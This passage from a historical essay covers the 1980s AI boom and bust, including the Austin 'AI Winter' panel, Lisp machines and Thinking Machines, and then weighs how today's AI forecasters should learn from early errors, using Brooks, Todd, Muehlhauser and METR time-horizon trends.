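Schank called that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in Austin, Texas, a "show for all the venture capitalists". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript of a panel there on whether the excitement would end badly. The panel's chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's vehicles would fail to roll and Strategic Computing would collapse. The Japanese government would get out of computing, every start-up would fail and the big companies would lose interest. Nobody would get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

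McDermott said that "some" called this condition the "AI Winter". People were evidently using the term already, though the panel usually gets the credit for introducing it. McDermott did not think the worst case very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

Schank was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and he expected the companies' presidents to complain to top Defense Department officials when the groups produced little. He also admitted that he had promised too much himself. When his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him so ten years earlier, Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he now thought fifty might not be enough.

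John McDermott, XCON's designer and the other McDermott on the panel, doubted that people with false expectations would withdraw their support when they learned the truth. He argued that a customer who got a helpful program would be pleased, even if it was less helpful than he had hoped, and that one who found that expert systems make mistakes would be better informed. This is a serious objection to the idea that hype causes AI winters, though his evidence was thin. When someone in the audience asked for successful expert systems other than XCON, he named several but conceded that he was not directly involved with them and was relying on what others had told him.

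Ron Ohlander, who managed AI programs at DARPA, expected a shake-out among the companies but thought that government funding would continue and probably grow. When a questioner reminded him that DARPA had dropped speech understanding in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of something similar happening again at "nil".

The transcript shows that Minsky did not give the warning at this panel, although popular accounts often say that he did, together with Schank. It lists five authors (the two McDermotts, Schank, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State and the journalist Mitchell Waldrop), and Ohlander also spoke. Minsky comes up only because Waldrop had served with him that week as an expert at a seminar organised by Isaac Asimov. The confusion may come from *Fortune*, which reported Minsky's and Schank's doubts together in the same year. John McCarthy spoke once, from the floor, to offer help to anyone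 who wanted to organise a workshop.

### The laboratory's companies

While Winston and Minsky were urging caution, people from their laboratory were selling computers during the AI boom. AI researchers needed machines with a lot of memory that could search through symbols quickly. Programmers at the laboratory had designed such a computer, the Lisp machine, with a processor built to run Lisp. Richard Greenblatt, who wrote Mac Hack, founded Lisp Machines Inc. in 1979 to sell it. A rival group from the laboratory started Symbolics in 1980. Roland and Shiman write that the laboratory lost many of its long-time programmers because of the machine's success.

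In 1981 Danny Hillis, still a graduate student at MIT, proposed a more ambitious project, the "Connection Machine". An ordinary computer of the time had one processor, which fetched data from memory a piece at a time. Hillis's machine would have more than 100,000 very simple processors, each with a little memory of its own, all carrying out the same instruction at once. He wanted it for AI programs that search large webs of linked facts. With a processor for each fact, the machine could check them all in the time an ordinary computer took to check one. This would greatly speed up the search of a fixed store of facts, but like any other gain in speed, it would do little about the combinatorial explosion.

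DARPA paid for the early work through the laboratory. According to Roland and Shiman, Minsky apparently suggested forming a company to market the machine, as a midpoint between university and industry. With his encouragement, Hillis and Cheryl Handler, who ran an economic consulting firm, founded Thinking Machines Corporation in June 1983. DARPA approved $3 million in 1984 for a prototype with about 16,000 processors, and the company used the award to raise another $16 million from private investors. It finished the prototype ahead of schedule in May 1985 and a version four times as large by the end of that year.

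The machine worked, but it never sold well commercially. Roland and Shiman put total sales at 150 in one place and 125 in another. DARPA bought at least 24, and businesses bought only about a tenth of the total. Many machines seem to have sat idle in research laboratories for lack of software. The company's revenue peaked at $92 million in 1992, but its best annual profit was $1 million, in 1990. It lost $20 million in 1993 and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994.

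### How the market collapsed

The makers of Lisp machines got into trouble well before that. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become fast enough to run Lisp, and they cost less, so customers had little reason to buy a special machine. A market that the historian Daniel Crevier valued at half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. had both failed by the early 1990s. The market would probably have collapsed even if expert systems had worked as well as promised, because customers could have run them on the cheaper computers.

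Expert systems had a different problem: they were expensive to keep up to date. Companies had bought software to replace scarce experts, then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Even at an assumed $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, which DEC could easily afford if it was really saving $40 million. A company whose system saved $100,000 a year could have paid for only one such person. Haigh concludes that few companies could sustain this investment, particularly as a shortage of specialists had driven up wages.

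One solution would have been a general-purpose expert system that anyone could load with rules for a new subject. In 1984 DARPA contracted two small California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one. Both produced useful software but not the general tool they had promised, and both largely returned to building systems for individual customers. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought they fell short because expert systems owed their success to clever specialised programming and AI had not yet found any general principles to build on. He told the two companies not to expect further support for these tools after their current contracts ended.

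DARPA's self-driving vehicle beat its speed target in a road test in November 1987, averaging 14 kilometres an hour instead of 10, and steered around plastic bins at lower speeds. The next day a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project on site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the contractor was spending much of its effort looking for existing techniques to get through each demonstration, instead of using the new research. DARPA then stopped developing the vehicle and kept it as a test bed, at $3–4 million a year, before cancelling it altogether in April 1988. The army had never much wanted the vehicle, and one officer objected that it was huge, slow and painted white.

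The vehicle did roll, but DARPA dropped it anyway. Haigh's claim that by the end of the decade the AI apocalypse was happening "just as described" in Austin is slightly overstated. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived, Japan kept its project going until 1992, and DARPA's speech recognition work progressed well. Budget cuts as well as disappointing results contributed to the retreat from Strategic Computing. But McDermott was right about the general direction. DARPA shifted its money toward fast numerical computing, the expert-system industry collapsed, and by 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

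### How much of this came from MIT

Most of the promises that failed came from outside the laboratory. Feigenbaum, at Stanford, did more than anyone to promote expert systems and to persuade people that Japan was a threat. He also co-founded three companies, including the two that DARPA paid to build a general-purpose expert system. XCON, the success that every expert-system salesman could cite, came from Carnegie Mellon. DARPA sold Strategic Computing to Congress on the assumption that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved, which is nearly the opposite of what Minsky told *Fortune*.

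MIT contributed mainly equipment to the boom. The Lisp machine made the boom easier to join, and investors lost money on it, but people bought it because they already believed in the programs. If nobody at MIT had built one, the boom would probably have gone ahead on other computers. The charge of overoptimism applies better to Thinking Machines, given its name and Minsky's part in founding it. But the company delivered its first machines early, and it went bankrupt years after the winter had begun.

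The warnings from the laboratory's leaders also seem to have had little influence. *Fortune* printed them in 1982 and 1984, where executives could read them, but by Russell and Norvig's account the AI industry kept growing, from a few million dollars a year at the start of the decade to billions in 1988.

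## What forecasters infer from the early errors

People who forecast AI today disagree about what to learn from Minsky's generation. Some would discount any optimistic forecast because the early ones failed so badly. Others think the old record is too small to justify a discount, and some point out that recent forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

### Reasons to discount optimism

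*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) traces the field's repeated overconfidence to four fallacies. The first is to treat success on a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The second is to assume that what people find hard is also hard for machines. The third is to be misled by the names researchers give their programs. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later chaired the Austin panel, advised anyone who had called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether he could still convince himself that it understood anything. The fourth is to assume that intelligence doesn't need a body.

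This argument is persuasive as history. Minsky's group took success at calculus and chess as a sign of general ability, and Winograd called part of SHRDLU a "heuristic understander". The point about bodies fits the history less well, since the laboratory worked on cameras and robot arms for years.

Mitchell expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue. She also listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, but ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later. The fallacies she described explain how a forecaster can be too optimistic, but they don't help anyone predict which optimistic forecasts will fail.

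Rodney Brooks was the MIT laboratory's last director, from 1997 to 2003 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he wrote that he had seen many cycles of hype and collapse since he entered the field in 1976, and that the current one was "the craziest" (Brooks, 2026). He argued that in every cycle people assumed the techniques then in fashion would eventually supply every ability anyone might want.

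Brooks (2026) writes in the essay *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* that "Things work until they don't." His example was steam power, which was first used to pump water out of coal mines in 1712 and later transformed factories, railways, shipping and electricity generation. Around 1900 it stopped driving new inventions because it was the wrong technology for aeroplanes. Neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may also stop driving new inventions, and Brooks says nobody knows when.

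This is a good reason to work on alternatives, but it is weak evidence about timelines. Someone who warned in 1780 that steam power would reach its limits would have been right, but 120 years early. The second half of Brooks's maxim, "Things don't work until they do", should also worry sceptics. Neural networks disappointed people for decades after *Perceptrons* and then succeeded.

### Brooks's own predictions

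Brooks's views deserve attention because on 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them every year since. In January 2026, he judged that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall.

Brooks's predictions about machines in the physical world support this. He said electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, which some people considered far too pessimistic, and in 2025 the share was below 8.5%. He thought a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a vehicle into a house as early as 2025. When he reviewed the whole list in July in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he had still not seen a plausible demonstration.

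Other cases are harder to score. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, Google's taxi company, seems to offer this already. Brooks puts Waymo in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he said would take much longer but differ from what companies originally promised. His reason is that Waymo's staff can intervene remotely when a car gets stuck. This describes the technology fairly, but many of Waymo's passengers would probably say that his prediction had failed.

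Brooks also predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (neural networks with many layers) between 2023 and 2027. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, arrived on time, but by his own account they are neural networks with even more layers, so he was wrong to expect something beyond deep learning.

He mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so he gets credit whenever a technology is late. His predictions are also mainly about cars, robots and spacecraft. Only one of the AI predictions, about a conversational agent with a long memory, is mainly about software that works with language, and none is about mathematics or programming. His record is good evidence that robots will take longer than their makers say, but much weaker evidence about AI that works entirely on a computer.

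### How little the old record contains

Muehlhauser did his 2016 study partly to find out whether forecasters should correct for past errors. He examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals. Only 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser gives 29 for the rest, which would make 75 in total. The correct figure must be 19, which also fits his statement that the three named groups account for about 70% of the forecasts.

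The forecasts were not a random sample either. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, began the collection. The institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders belonged to the circle of futurists. Muehlhauser thought that people with different contacts, in machine learning for example, might have found quite different forecasts. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from the collection.

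He also found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of the early forecasts. A forecaster who trusts today's experts less because of the errors of the 1960s may therefore be repeating a correction that the experts have already made.

The early errors were large, and the best-known ones all went in the same direction, which makes them too easy to dismiss completely. Muehlhauser tried to work out whether he would have made them himself. He thought he might well have believed optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours and spent most of that time talking to them. With more than 40 hours, as an analyst for a funder such as DARPA, he thought his views would probably have been closer to those of the sceptics Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read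 Dreyfus.

Muehlhauser admits that this is a guess made with hindsight. Shannon was also a less reliable guide than it suggests. Mitchell quotes him as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. That same year he told the panel with Pierce that computers had unusual trouble with judgment and insight. An analyst who consulted Shannon could have come away either optimistic or doubtful. Still, Dreyfus's report was available from 1965, and by 1970 Minsky and Papert were describing the combinatorial explosion to ARPA. Looking for technical problems of that kind would have worked better in the 1960s than distrusting optimists in general.

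### A worked correction

The simplest way for a forecaster to apply a discount anyway is to divide the time that has passed since an old forecast by the time it allowed, then multiply the time allowed in today's forecasts by that ratio. AI still falls short of people at some kinds of intellectual work, so using the time up to 2026 gives a minimum for the ratio.

| Forecast | Years allowed | Years passed by 2026 | Too short by a factor of at least | A five-year forecast becomes at least |
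|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1961 ("within our lifetime", taken as his own) | 55 | 65 | 1.2 | 6 years |
| Simon, 1960 | 20 | 66 | 3.3 | 17 years |
| Minsky, 1967 ("within a generation") | 25 to 30 | 59 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 10 to 12 years |
| Minsky as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | 3 to 8 | 56 | 7 to 19 | 35 to 93 years |

Someone who now expects human-level AI in 2031 would move the date to about 2036 based on the longer reading of Minsky's 1967 forecast. The date would be 2061 based on even the longest period in the *Life* quotation, which Minsky denied saying. Choosing between these dates, 25 years apart, depends largely on whether Brad Darrach reported one conversation accurately.

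Historians can also make the errors look worse than they were. Haigh (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, writes that in 1960 Simon predicted superhuman general intelligence "within a decade". Simon's published forecast allowed twenty years, and halving that period doubles the correction forecasters infer from his error.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts have tended to err in the opposite direction, by underestimating AI progress. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the forecasts that he and others had made over the previous 18 months and concluded that he had underestimated how fast AI would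 progress.

His clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 or later, as a member of a forecasting panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. He was still more optimistic than most of the panel. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

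AI researchers were even further off about unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median respondent expected that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it took 21 months, and the median forecast of more than 29 years was about 17 times too long. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

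He blames two mistakes for his early forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly return to the older, slower trend. He also didn't appreciate that, on the kind of curve these scores follow, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Shannon described a similar mistake in 1963, writing that people extrapolate along a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative". Four years later Minsky made a forecast that was far too optimistic, so adjusting every forecast upward, as Shannon's rule suggests, is no safer than discounting every forecast.

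These results are hard to reconcile with Brooks's comment in January 2026 that more training doesn't necessarily improve language models and that the important work lay in "boxing things in" with controls. Todd lists four drivers of progress that have kept working, and two of them are kinds of training.

Todd's review has limits. It covers only 18 months, while Minsky was looking a generation ahead. Both of Todd's clear misses were on tests with checkable answers. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and his central estimate of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He had correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

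The leaders of AI companies were the only group he found mostly too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18, or one to three times as long as forecast. They are also the people most like Minsky in 1967, since they run the organisations that build the technology. The ratio for his 1967 forecast, 2.0 to 2.4, falls within the same range. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests modestly discounting the builders' forecasts and not discounting those of outside experts.

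### Whether a measured trend is different

Minsky had no measurements to extrapolate from. He told Pierce that computers were solving much harder problems than before, but didn't say how to measure difficulty. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best publicly available models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

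Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over six doublings. If the trend continued at the same rate, models would reach 2,000 hours in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. At the slower rate of 2019 to 2025, slightly less than two doublings a year, it would take a little over three years. Either forecast could be shown to be wrong within months, whereas Minsky's 1967 forecast could not strictly be shown to be wrong before the 1990s.

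METR's trend also bears on the combinatorial explosion, which was the main reason the early programs failed because it kept them from progressing from short plans to long ones. If the symbolic programs of the 1970s had doubled the length of the tasks they could handle every few months, the laboratory's optimism would have been much easier to defend.

But AI forecasters have used measured trends before. The few forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser found from the 1970s and 1980s were based on the growth of computing power, though the forecasters had to guess how much of it human-level intelligence would need. Forecasters who use METR's trend must similarly guess how it relates to human-level intelligence, because long software tasks with checkable answers are only part of the intellectual work that people do.

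METR has begun to test models on some tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of programming problems because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder because success may take years to confirm. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

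The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the trend overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. He compared METR-style estimates for particular models with data from inside the companies that made them. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times those in Google's.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If task lengths in real work were also doubling every 3.6 months, they would trail the benchmark by about 18 months, which a forecaster could add to the predicted date. Naam's more serious claim is that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If so, the delay gets longer every month, and nobody can use the benchmark to date human-level AI without measuring real work separately. Four months of data from one company aren't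 enough to establish whether the delay is growing.

Even people who know the measurements well can misjudge them. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast seemed much too conservative. She also warned that the estimate was very noisy, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours comes from a different set of tasks, but it is close to her original forecast, so she may have abandoned that forecast too soon.

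### What a fall in funding would show

A bad forecast need not lead to an AI winter. According to Haigh, AI in the last century was mostly academic, funded by governments, and rarely left the laboratory. It is now mostly commercial, funded by investors, and reaches huge numbers of people through the big technology companies. Critics used to call AI empty hype, but are now more likely to call it too powerful.

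Haigh was sceptical about chatbots, and some of his column has dated quickly. He wrote that few if any companies had shown major savings from generative AI, and that faith was driving the investment boom. By July 2026, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. That revenue shows that customers are willing to pay for generative AI, though it doesn't prove that they save money by using it.

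Haigh's argument about investors has lasted better, because he expects them to lose money even if AI lives up to the hype. Railways transformed the United States in the 19th century, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them, and J.P. Morgan made his fortune by buying up struggling lines cheaply. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the most valuable company in the world. By the time Haigh wrote, its sales and profits had grown, but it was no longer among the top 50.

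A crash in AI shares would not show that forecasts of AI's abilities were wrong. The market for Lisp machines, for example, collapsed because cheaper computers could run the same programs. Spending can also stay roughly level while the programs it pays for stall, as ARPA's AI spending did in the mid-1970s.

A funding crash could still delay the advances that today's forecasts predict. Minsky's group ran on less than a million dollars a year, whereas Brooks puts the cost of training a new language model in the billions. If investors stopped paying, progress would probably slow, and a forecaster who had judged the technology correctly would still get the date wrong. If time horizons stopped growing while spending continued to rise, that would be much stronger evidence against the forecasts.
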